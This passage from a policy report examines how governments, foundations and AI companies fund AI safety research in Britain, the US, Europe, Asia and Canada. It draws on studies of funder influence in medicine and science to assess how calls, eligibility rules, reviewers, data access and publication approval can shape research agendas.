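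The more serious objection is that AISI tests models made by companies that help fund its programmes. A tester may hesitate to publish a harsh report about a donor, even if nobody asks for leniency. This is less likely because OpenAI's £5.6 million equals only about 9% of the institute's planned budget for 2026–27 and pays outside researchers, so no tester would lose a job without it. The institute depends on OpenAI far more for access to its models, and a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. Companies would have that power even if they donated nothing, so refusing donations would not make the testing independent.

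Co-funding has a stronger effect on which questions researchers study. One of the fund's criteria is how a proposal fits the needs of industry or regulators. The priorities page suggests lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research as sources of ideas, although it also invites proposals on unlisted problems. These organisations have done much of the field's work, so the advice is sensible, but it steers newcomers towards questions that companies already ask.

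British ministers want much the same research as the companies do. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research tackles it directly. Company money therefore makes the fund larger without making its aims much more varied. The fund accepts studies of policy and governance if they fit its priorities, but a study of whether companies should delay a new model would be an awkward fit with its aim of making AI easier to trust, whichever member of the coalition paid for it.

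## Funding in the United States, Europe and Asia

In Britain, AI companies added money to research that ministers had already decided to fund, whereas in the United States a philanthropic foundation's money helped start a federal programme on AI safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, opened the programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023 and planned to spend $20 million on it over two years.

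### A federal programme with a foundation behind it

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers, a quarter of the programme's $20 million if that total included the gift. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was the other partner. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a notice on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, mentions a year of negotiation and describes Open Philanthropy's support as essential to creating the programme. This is a supporter's judgement, but it is plausible because the talks must have begun around early 2022, months before ChatGPT brought AI safety to most governments' attention.

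NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gave the foundations little power over the awards. The agency ran the peer review and chose the winners, and foundation employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The foundations could observe, read the proposals and see reviews with the reviewers' names removed, so they could learn which good proposals narrowly missed out and fund those themselves. The British-led Alignment Project has looser rules and lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

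Any influence the foundations had probably came earlier, when the partners chose the programme's subject. The call invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of models, and its examples of unsafe behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". Both ideas are central to alignment research. NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy, which made it harder for teams to relabel their ordinary work as safety research.

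Applicants also had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. A mathematician or an engineer could do that easily, but a sociologist asking whether a hospital should use a system at all would have struggled. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers, perhaps because it already funded computer security through other programmes.

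NSF's terms protected applicants better than Canada's do in one respect. They barred universities from promising their own money to strengthen a bid, so a team without a wealthy partner was at no disadvantage. The Canadian federal fund behind IVADO, by contrast, rewards bidders for attracting outside resources. NSF grants were worth up to $800,000 over a maximum of three years, or up to $1.5 million over a maximum of four.

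### What the American grants paid for

The first round funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9 million, according to NSF. About half concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team is building a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and steps in when they become unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia are generating rare but realistic road situations to expose faults in driving software. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, are working on electricity systems that must cope with unexpected events.

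Only two projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, develops checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT and covers near-term and long-term safety. In the other, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign are writing algorithms to verify that a model's output stays within set limits.

Open Philanthropy categorized its gift under potential risks from advanced AI, so it probably would not have chosen so many projects on robots and power grids. Their selection is fairly good evidence that NSF's reviewers made their own decisions. It also shows a limit to what a donor can achieve by funding research through a public agency, because most applicants already worked on the safety of machines and proposed what they knew how to do. Some of their methods may also apply to language models. For example, a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studies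 how to detect inputs unlike anything in a system's training data.

The programme was small by NSF's standards. NSF's *Super Intelligence* (the current administration's term for all AI) puts the agency's spending on the field at more than $700 million a year. The planned $10 million a year for safety would be at most 1.4% of that, although other NSF grants may fund similar work under different names.

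The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Peer review at the agency may also change. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that a proposed federal rule would let political appointees choose which research proposals receive money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that NSF awards would continue to depend on merit. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science rather than making AI safe.

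### AI Forge, the nearest successor

The closest thing to a replacement is AI Forge, which NSF and the defence research agency DARPA announced in June 2026. A different set of people chose its research topics. According to *AI Forge* (DARPA, 2026), representatives of leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and other officials agreed on 15 research challenges. DARPA's account of that process does not mention the university researchers who will do the work. They may propose any method, but each proposal must address one of the 15 challenges.

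Academics also have less say in selecting proposals. According to AI Forge's website, a governing council shortlists the proposals, hears the teams present them and picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the contracts. Eleven of the 13 government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and agencies that will identify, fund and manage the research. AI companies may therefore help choose the projects as well as the topics.

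| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of project | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Largest award | $1.5m | $1.5m in the first cycle |
| Applications per university | No limit | One per cycle |
| Who may lead | Researchers at US universities and non-profits | US citizens and permanent residents at US universities and military academies |
| Topics | A broad theme | 15 challenges, which the programme revisits every six months |

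The limit of one proposal per university matters most for independence, because it gives the university part of the choice over which research is funded. Its administration must sign a letter of endorsement, and with only one chance per cycle it has a strong incentive to back the proposal that best suits the sponsors. The short projects add to the pressure, because a doctorate in the United States usually takes around five years and a student could begin one on a topic that AI Forge drops before the thesis is half finished.

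Much of AI Forge's agenda is still recognisably safety research. One of its three themes, AI control, includes work on keeping meaningful human control over future, more capable systems, which is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than most of what NSF funded in 2023. The second theme, interpretability, was also part of the earlier NSF call. The third is adversarial robustness, or keeping a system reliable when someone attacks it. NSF had excluded defence against attackers three years earlier, but the topic is of obvious interest to a defence agency.

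The publication terms are also more open than the sponsors might suggest. Proposals must qualify as fundamental research, a category the US government uses for work whose results researchers normally publish. Teams should release what they build under permissive open-source licences. In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to know how the council uses its power.

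### How Europe chooses its topics

The European Union pays for research on trustworthy AI mainly through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. European Commission officials draft the topics, representatives of the member states vote on the plans, and independent experts score the proposals. Most projects need partners from at least three countries. One such project is ELSA, a network for research on secure and safe AI that started in 2022 and was led by CISPA, a German information security centre.

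No single ministry can easily redirect a project of this kind, since the money comes from a common budget and the partners work under several governments. But the Commission also writes Europe's AI rules and promotes its AI industry, and the research topics it sets reflect both jobs. A researcher who wants to study something else can apply to the European Research Council, another part of Horizon Europe. It sets no topics and funds individual researchers for up to five years on the strength of their ideas. Of the public funders described here, it leaves researchers freest to choose their questions, but AI safety proposals must compete with the rest of science.

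### State testing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the government. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST officials put its current budget at $11 million and have asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

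That request would more than double the budget. Its first stated purpose is to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, in pursuit of "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre would also test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse leading Chinese models. These tests could find serious dangers, but the stated purposes leave little room for research on whether American AI should spread more slowly.

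Congress has not settled how much funding the centre will get. A bill to give it a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. On 12 November 2026 the spending bill for fiscal 2027 was still a draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The funding gap is wider under the British government's plans, which give the institute £60 million for 2026–27. That is about $80 million, or eight times the American centre's $10 million.

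Britain's institute pays outside researchers, while the American centre's NIST AI Consortium asks them to contribute. Members supply expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The consortium grew out of a group of more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, that served the centre under the centre's earlier name. A large company can easily lend an engineer to one of the consortium's six task groups, but a university laboratory has to find the salary elsewhere. This probably gives companies more weight in deciding how to measure AI.

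In Asia and Australia, governments mostly placed their institutes inside existing organisations:

- Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry.
- South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the science ministry.
- India's IT ministry announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and technical institutes, so most of its research takes place outside government.
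- Australia's institute belongs to the federal industry department.

All four parent ministries also promote their country's AI industry, as ISED does in Canada. South Korea and Australia have published figures for one kind of research, on AI-generated content, which they fund as part of an international effort.

### Universities as the state's institute

In 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and the National Research Foundation had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. Its director is a professor, Lam Kwok Yan. The university stands between the funders and the researchers, much as CIFAR does between ISED and its chairs in Canada. This protects the researchers' independence less than the Canadian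 arrangement does, however, because the centre also represents Singapore abroad and has to take on the government's tasks.

China has several AI safety centres instead of a single national institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to other governments' institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, which comes under the education ministry, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs. A Chinese safety researcher may therefore have more than one public source of money, like a Mila professor funded by both the Canadian and Québec governments. But all of the Chinese sources answer to the same ruling party, so none of them is likely to fund work on a subject the party rejects.

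### Joint money from the international network

In November 2024, ten members, including the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) uses the new name. Alongside the launch, governments and private donors promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and cloned voices. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the contributions.

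| Contributor | Promised | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8m | One year; covers AI work in partner countries, only partly on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | Scholarship that fits the network's agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year | Four years, $7.2m in all |
| Australia, through its national science agency, CSIRO | About $1.4m a year | No end date given |
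| AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies finance | $1m | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | For 2025 |

The total of more than $11 million includes only one year of Korean and Australian funding. Including all four years of Korean funding would raise it to nearly $17 million. USAID's share, about a third of the $11 million, was the least certain because the US government dismantled the agency in 2025. For the rest of the first-year funding, private donors had promised about $4.3 million, and South Korea and Australia about $3.2 million.

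Each contributor kept its own money and made its own awards, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes supplied only a shared list of priorities. That list, *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, was led by Australia and Canada. It covers safeguards inside models, ways to show that content is AI-generated, and the effects of such content as it spreads online. All the members could agree on these subjects, since no government defends fraud or child sexual abuse material. Topics that divide governments, such as whether to limit the development of advanced models, would be much harder to include because every member must consent to the list.

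The Alignment Project shares decisions more than the network does, since applications to all its funders go through one process. It also has roughly three times the funding the network announced.

### Paying for questions a government would not ask

The table compares the public funders for which yearly figures or project limits are available. The amounts for Korea and Australia cover only work on synthetic content, which may be a small part of what either government spends on safety.

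| Body | Yearly budget | Channel | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10m planned in 2023 and 2024; closed | Grants to universities and non-profits | Researchers, within a theme that NSF shared with two foundations |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5m per project | Contracts with US universities | Officials and AI companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m in 2026; $28m requested for 2027 | State testing body | Its managers, under the Commerce Department |
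| UK AI Security Institute | £60m planned for 2026–27, before October's increase | State testing body that also gives grants | Its managers in-house; grantees within its priorities |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10m on average, from its first C$50m | Grants through CIFAR; government research | Researchers at CIFAR; officials elsewhere |
| South Korea | $1.8m | The state institute's research programme | Government, on the network's topic |
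| Australia | A$2.2m | National science agency | Government, on the network's topic |

An agency at arm's length can fund work that ministers would not think of, but someone still has to create the programme. NSF had the reviewers and the legal power to make grants, and a foundation supplied a quarter of the money. A foundation acting alone can fund research that no ministry would, such as a study of how a country might slow AI development. Critics object that this gives a few wealthy donors too much influence over the field. The NSF model partly addresses that objection because public reviewers chose the projects, although the donors still helped decide to create the programme.

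Researchers can also seek funding from another country's government. Britain's Alignment Project has funded researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford, so an American professor whose subject the US government no longer favours could apply there if the fund reopens. AI Forge, by contrast, funds only American institutions. Foreign funding helps only where the two governments disagree, and they mostly agree on the value of making AI easier to adopt. A professor who wants to argue for slower adoption would probably do better applying to the European Research Council, which doesn't prescribe topics, or to a foundation.

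## How a funder can shape research

A professor who turns to another government or a foundation still has to win that funder's competition and accept its terms. Every funder makes a series of decisions between announcing the money and seeing the results, and any of them can affect the research. The table lists seven ways a funder can influence research, roughly in the order a grantee encounters them. The middle column shows which part of research independence each one affects.

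| Route | Freedom it affects | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the call | Choosing questions | The text of the call; a shift in topics among the awards |
| Eligibility and partner rules | Choosing questions | Public rules, but no record of the people who never applied |
| Choice of reviewers | Choosing questions | Reviewers' names and the rejected proposals |
| Control of data, models or computing | Choosing questions and reaching findings | Access agreements; studies that outsiders cannot repeat |
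| Power to approve publication | Publishing and speaking | A clause in the contract; a long gap between the end of a study and its appearance |
| Prospect of renewal | All three | A change of topic or tone as a grant nears its end |
| Researchers' own caution | All three | Almost none, except in confidential surveys and interviews |

### Writing the call

A call for proposals sets the subject and often how many marks a proposal earns for fitting it. Calls range from AI Forge's 15 fixed challenges to CIFAR's broad themes. Even a funder's mild preference can change what a field studies over a few years, without anyone behaving badly.

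Suppose a ministry funds 20 projects a year. In the first year it receives 50 proposals on topic A, such as testing chatbots before release, and 50 on topic B, such as the effect of chatbots on jobs. Reviewers mark every proposal out of 100 for quality, and each topic has one proposal at every mark from 51 to 100. The ministry is a little more interested in A, so its call for proposals openly gives those on A four extra marks.

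Without the extra marks, the ten best proposals on each topic would win. With them, topic A wins 12 awards and topic B wins eight, because two A proposals with 89 and 90 marks for quality replace two B proposals with 91 and 92.

After seeing the results, some researchers change topic. If A's share of each year's applications is halfway between its shares of the previous year's applications and awards, it rises from 50% in the first round to 55% in the second, because A received 60% of the first-round awards. Proposals remain equally good on both topics.

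| Round | Applications on A | Applications on B | Awards to A | Awards to B | Success rate, A | Success rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 12 | 8 | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 13 | 7 | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 14 | 6 | 23% | 15% |

Although the ministry never increases the extra marks, after three rounds it has funded 39 projects on A and 21 on B, instead of 30 on each. A's success rate remains about 50% higher than B's, so researchers still have a reason to switch to A. All 60 studies may be careful and honest, in which case there is an agenda effect but no sponsorship effect.

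An outsider would struggle to measure this effect. Even if the ministry had no preference, A would win at least 12 of the first 20 awards about 23% of the time by chance. Comparing three years of awards with three years of applications would help, but A accounted for 165 of the 300 applications, so the outsider would expect a neutral ministry to give it 33 awards. The outsider would count six extra projects and miss the other three, which came from applicants adjusting to the ministry's preference.

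Dropping the extra marks would not restore the balance. By the fourth year, A would make up 65% of the applications, so a neutral ministry would give it 13 of the 20 awards. Under the assumed rule, the mix would then stay at 65 to 35 indefinitely. In practice, some researchers would return to B because it interests them, so how long the imbalance lasts would depend largely on how easily researchers change topic.

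### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on how funders shape research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Most NIH grants go to ideas that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also calls for applications on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much extra money would persuade a scientist to take on less familiar work. The estimate is based on how closely each scientist's earlier work matched each call, how much money the call offered and whether the scientist applied.

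Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would need to expect to receive roughly $4 million before changing 30% of the content of their research, which is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a scientist's decision to apply depended far more on how well the call matched their earlier work than on the money available.

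Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits at NIH. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded within four to five years.

Established scientists therefore probably change subjects much more slowly than the applicants in the example. A call for proposals on a new subject mostly attracts people who already work near it. The average award in Britain's Alignment Project is about £450,000, roughly a seventh of Myers's $4 million, so it is more likely to fund these people than to persuade others to switch subjects.

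A funder may need less money to get AI researchers to change topic than medical researchers. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, animals and ethical approvals, while a computer scientist may need only a new dataset and some computing time. Students take even less money to redirect, because they have little earlier work to abandon. If the mix of topics in AI safety shifts quickly, it will probably be through new doctoral students rather than their professors.

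Steering research also has benefits. Myers found that funding calls on set topics seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of such calls.

### Eligibility and partner rules

Rules about who may apply and what the money may pay for take effect before any reviewer reads a proposal. If a programme requires an industrial partner, it excludes questions that no company wants answered. If it allows only one proposal per university, as AI Forge does, university administrators make part of the selection. These rules are usually public, but their effect is hard to measure because most apply from the programme's first day, so there is no earlier period to compare.

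In August 2001 President George W. Bush's administration restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* by tracking all the later papers that cited the main papers on these cells from before the policy. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. This let them estimate how much stem cell research Americans would have produced without the restriction.

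American output fell 35–40% below that estimate, with most of the gap in 2001–2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007. Output recovered almost fully at elite universities, and it fell less for teams with foreign partners than for purely American ones. Based partly on conversations with the scientists, Furman and colleagues concluded that the elite universities had found other money and that working with colleagues in less restrictive countries gave researchers another way to continue.

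A government restriction does the most lasting damage to researchers without a rich university or foreign partners. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funder's conditions most often when the field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the funder's reasons. AI safety is an exciting field, and foundations and companies already pay for much of it. If one ministry stopped funding research on loss of control, the best-connected laboratories would probably carry on, while a lone professor at a smaller university might have to stop.

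### Choosing the reviewers

Some funders separate the people who judge proposals from those who control the money. At NIH, Myers writes, panels organised by scientific field judge the quality of applications, which then compete for the budgets of institutes organised mostly by disease. An institute that wants a certain kind of project cannot simply raise its score. Funders that choose both the panel and the winners have more influence, even if they never discuss a particular proposal with a reviewer.

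Reviewers often sincerely believe that their own methods are best. Mathematicians on a panel will probably favor proofs, and company engineers tools that a company could use. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process called industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. Their grants lead to papers, and their papers lead to promotion, so over time their approach gains prestige.

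Industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce favourable results, can tilt the literature as a whole towards the funder even when every researcher works freely and reports exactly what they found. The same could happen with public money if a ministry kept choosing review panels from one school of thought. An outsider would need to see the rejected proposals as well as the reviewers' names to detect it.

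### Data, models and computing

Technology companies control much of the data that scientists need to study their products, an advantage most industries lack. An epidemiologist can recruit smokers without asking a tobacco company, but a researcher studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users may need the platform's permission, and one testing an unreleased AI model needs the developer's. The company can refuse access and so prevent a question from being studied.

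Control also affects findings, because a company can try several designs in private and publish the one it likes best. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of studies on Meta's platforms. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, researchers at Meta used a lenient statistical threshold, accepting results that luck alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran jointly with outsiders, used a much stricter test. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% after people withdrew from the platform. This would have been statistically significant under the looser threshold, but it was not after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they were testing.

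Correcting for many tests is good practice, so neither choice proves bad faith. The problem is the difference between the two choices, which someone who read only one of the studies would not notice.

Governments have a weaker version of this power when they allot computing time or share official data. The UK AI Security Institute grants access to others, and it depends on companies for access when it tests their models. If an access agreement were published, another team could see which experiments the owner allows and ask to run the same ones.

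### Approval to publish

Influencing publication is the only way of shaping research for which the evidence against governments is stronger than the evidence against companies. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues contacted the researchers behind 208 published trials of programmes on diet, exercise, smoking, drugs, alcohol and sexual health. Half replied, and 18 of the 98 who answered questions about their funders said the funder had tried to interfere in at least one of seven ways, such as delaying results until after an election or asking for different conclusions.

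The most common complaint, from nine researchers, was that the funder was reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable. Six of them were funded by government bodies whose main job was not research, such as ministries and local councils, two by dedicated research agencies, and one by a mixture of sources. No researcher funded only by companies or charities reported any interference, but the sample is too small to show that companies behave better.

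The study is also too small to show whether arm's-length funding protects researchers. Some kind of interference affected 28% of trials with funding from ministries and similar bodies, compared with 19% of those with funding from research agencies, but the difference could be due to chance. A real difference in that direction would make sense, because ministries often run the programmes being tested and research agencies rarely do.

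The true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the researchers who didn't reply had experienced interference, to 59%, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think the 18% rate among those who replied is too low, partly because they started from published papers and so could not reach anyone whose funder had blocked publication completely. They also cite an earlier survey in which 21% of Australian public health researchers reported that a government funder had suppressed their work in the previous five and a half years.

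Delaying publication can matter as much as banning it. Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, found that the Department of Health had deliberately held back key findings, so Parliament made a critical decision about a minimum price for alcohol without them. Many Australian government contracts require researchers to get the funder's approval before publishing, while Britain's Alignment Project lets each funder decide on limits case by case. If the contract is public, a clause is the easiest evidence of funder control to find. If no clause is available, an outsider can compare the date a study finished with the date it appeared.

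### The prospect of renewal

A funder who never interferes with a grant can still influence a researcher who hopes to win another. This pressure grows as competition for grants increases, and researchers whose own salaries depend on grants have the most to lose. NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds 10%, according to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, an interview with Mike Lauer, who ran the agency's external grants from 2015.

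When public money runs out, many researchers turn to private money, which changes what happens to their work. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied grants at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered, a pattern that suggests politics or budgets caused the cut rather than a lack of good ideas. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on those fields with about 16,700 in fields without such cuts.

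| Outcome | Change after the federal cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |

The lost publications tended to be more basic and more widely cited, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. The effects came from researchers who had not recently won an award, which fits the idea that people are most exposed when they need a new grant. The changes in patents and companies look large partly because both are rare. In any year, about one researcher in 430 was an inventor on a patent, so even if that rate doubled, nearly all researchers would still not have one.

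Babina and colleagues think the main reason is the funding terms. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, whereas company contracts often give the sponsor broad rights to them. Among patents owned by private companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if funders and patents had been matched at random.

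If a government stopped funding alignment research, academics might be pushed towards AI companies, and some of the methods they develop could become company property. Foundations, which usually have no product to protect, might prevent much of this by funding the research themselves, but researchers would then depend on a handful of donors.

### Researchers' own caution

Some researchers avoid a subject because they expect the funder to dislike it, even if the funder would not have minded. Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025), in *How governments influence public health research*, searched for evidence on government-funded university studies and found only 17 relevant documents, which together described 126 ways governments had exerted influence. Eleven documents described direct influence, such as delaying publication, and 14 described indirect influence, such as threatening a researcher's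 contract. Only four described subtle influence, such as an atmosphere of job insecurity or shared political beliefs.

Subtle influence may be more common than four documents suggest, because it is hard to notice. Senior and colleagues cite research suggesting that academics who work closely with policymakers may unconsciously start proposing the projects policymakers want. For this reason, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* warns against relying on surveys to detect a funder's influence. This warning applies to the Canadian government's survey of its CIFAR chairs, whose answers could miss influence as easily as exaggerate it.

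The review by Senior and colleagues shows that governments do influence research, but it cannot show how often, because nearly all of its documents came from Britain or Australia and people are more likely to write about bad experiences than uneventful ones. Thirteen documents described negative influence. In one of the better cases, officials in New South Wales helped set priorities for research on sexual health, which made the results more likely to affect policy. The same contact with officials can make research more useful to a ministry but also less likely to challenge it.

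### From drug trials to AI safety

The strongest evidence that funding affects findings comes from company-funded medical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, reviews 75 papers that compare studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

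Poor technique does not seem to explain the higher success rate of company-sponsored drug studies. They did as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would raise the success rate without any bias. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, and better drugs would not explain that.

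A sponsor can gain a lot by choosing what its drug is compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors can't tell from such a trial, even a flawless one, whether a competitor's drug is better.

Companies also affect which subjects researchers study. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes Alice Fabbri and colleagues' review of 36 articles on this. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by funder and found that companies tended to favour research on products and activities that could be sold. Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which showed attempts to build research agendas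 that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them in court. The other ten were based on researchers' accounts of their experiences. The documents are especially valuable because they show what the companies intended, whereas a difference in topics could arise simply because companies and governments need different information.

The studies of public funders mostly don't measure whether results suit the funder. Myers and Furman and colleagues measured changes in topics and output, and McCrabb and colleagues counted attempts to interfere with reporting. Babina and colleagues compared the effects of public and private money on publications, patents and new companies. None of them provides a government equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27, so it would be wrong to apply that figure to a ministry's AI safety grants.

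The comparison with medicine may not hold even for company-funded AI safety research. Drug trials have similar enough questions and methods that reviewers can pool dozens of them. Safety research includes mathematical proofs, new training methods and attempts to break a model's defences, and many of these have no result that obviously suits the sponsor. The closest match to a drug trial is a developer paying for a test of its own model. The developer could gain by choosing easy test questions or comparing its model with an outdated rival, much as a drug company gains by comparing its drug with a placebo.

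Governments are even harder to predict, because it is not clear which results they want. A ministry promoting AI might prefer to hear that chatbots are safe. A safety institute seeking a larger budget might benefit from evidence that chatbots are dangerous, and so might the researchers who depend on its grants. The two pressures could partly cancel out within one government, or one could dominate after an election. A study that looked only for bias towards reassuring results would miss any bias towards alarming ones.

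## The dispute over funder ties in Montréal

In the three main critical studies of AI funding in Montréal, critics traced people, money and incentives, and argued that researchers, governments and companies had grown too close. They did not compare research by funder, as reviewers of drug trials did to measure a sponsorship effect. All three studies date from 2020 and 2021, before Canada had an AI safety programme, so they cover AI research in general.

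### Who sat on whose board

In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (2020), Colleret, a doctoral student at the Université du Québec à Montréal, and Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science there, investigated who steers the province's public AI money. They listed the people who ran or advised Mila, IVADO, CIFAR's AI programmes and the federal advisory council on AI. They added the committee that advised Québec's government on AI and three bodies that bring AI to businesses: IVADO Labs, the supply chain consortium Scale AI, and the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. The list had 88 people as of September 2019. They then used software to draw a network linking any two people who sat on the same body.

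Yoshua Bengio had links to 77 of the others. Hélène Desmarais, a businesswoman who chaired or co-chaired three of the organisations, and Martha Crago, a vice-principal of McGill University, each had 43, the next highest number. A link shows only that two people shared a committee, so someone who joins a board of 20 gains 19 links even if they never take part in its discussions. Colleret and Gingras acknowledge that their map shows little about what each person does, which limits what they can conclude about effects. They also did not map any other industry or city, so it is unclear whether Québec's AI network was unusually tight or typical of a small province with few research universities.

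Colleret and Gingras's most telling evidence concerns the provincial advisory committee. Six of its 17 members and observers held posts at Mila. One co-chair was the rector of the Université de Montréal, and the other, the investor Pierre Boivin, had become chairman of Mila's board in July 2017. In 2018 the committee recommended that Québec give Mila C$80 million, C$15 million of it conditional on meeting milestones, and keep supporting IVADO and Scale AI. Colleret and Gingras say this directly benefited everyone on the committee except two civil servants. This claim goes too far, because for at least three other members their own table lists no post at any of the bodies the committee favoured. They accuse nobody of breaking the law, and note that the federal conflict of interest act covers only public officials.

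Québec set aside C$100 million for AI in Montréal in 2017, before it created the committee, so the committee's members had more influence over how the province divided the money than over whether to spend it. Boivin may have had earlier influence, since he also sat on an economic council that urged the government to back AI.

Mila was tied to companies more through people than through money. Of the 20 Mila researchers whom Colleret and Gingras list as receiving CIFAR chairs in 2018 and 2019, nine also had a position at a company such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Samsung. In the year to March 2019, Mila received about C$14.5 million from governments and C$458,000, about 3% as much, in industry sponsorships and research contracts. Colleret and Gingras use these figures to show that taxpayers mostly paid for an institute that presented itself as a partner of industry. The figures also suggest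 that companies had little control over Mila's budget, and that any influence they had came through shared staff and board seats.

Colleret and Gingras infer that this network steered public money towards deep learning at the expense of other research. They have good evidence of the government's priorities. In 2019 Québec gave Mila, IVADO, IVADO Labs and Scale AI just over C$80 million, about C$20 million more than the entire budget of the agency that funds the province's natural science and engineering. An imbalance of that size could well change what scientists study, but Colleret and Gingras did not compare publications from before and after the money arrived to see whether any scientist changed subject. They also expected the excitement about AI to fade as it had for nanotechnology, and so far that forecast has been wrong.

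### Where the federal money went

For *Politique et financement de l’intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), Brandusescu, then a professor of practice at McGill, searched the federal database of grants and contributions for terms such as "machine learning". She found 1,322 awards between September 2007 and June 2020, worth C$1.1 billion. She also interviewed 53 officials, executives, lawyers, campaigners and academics.

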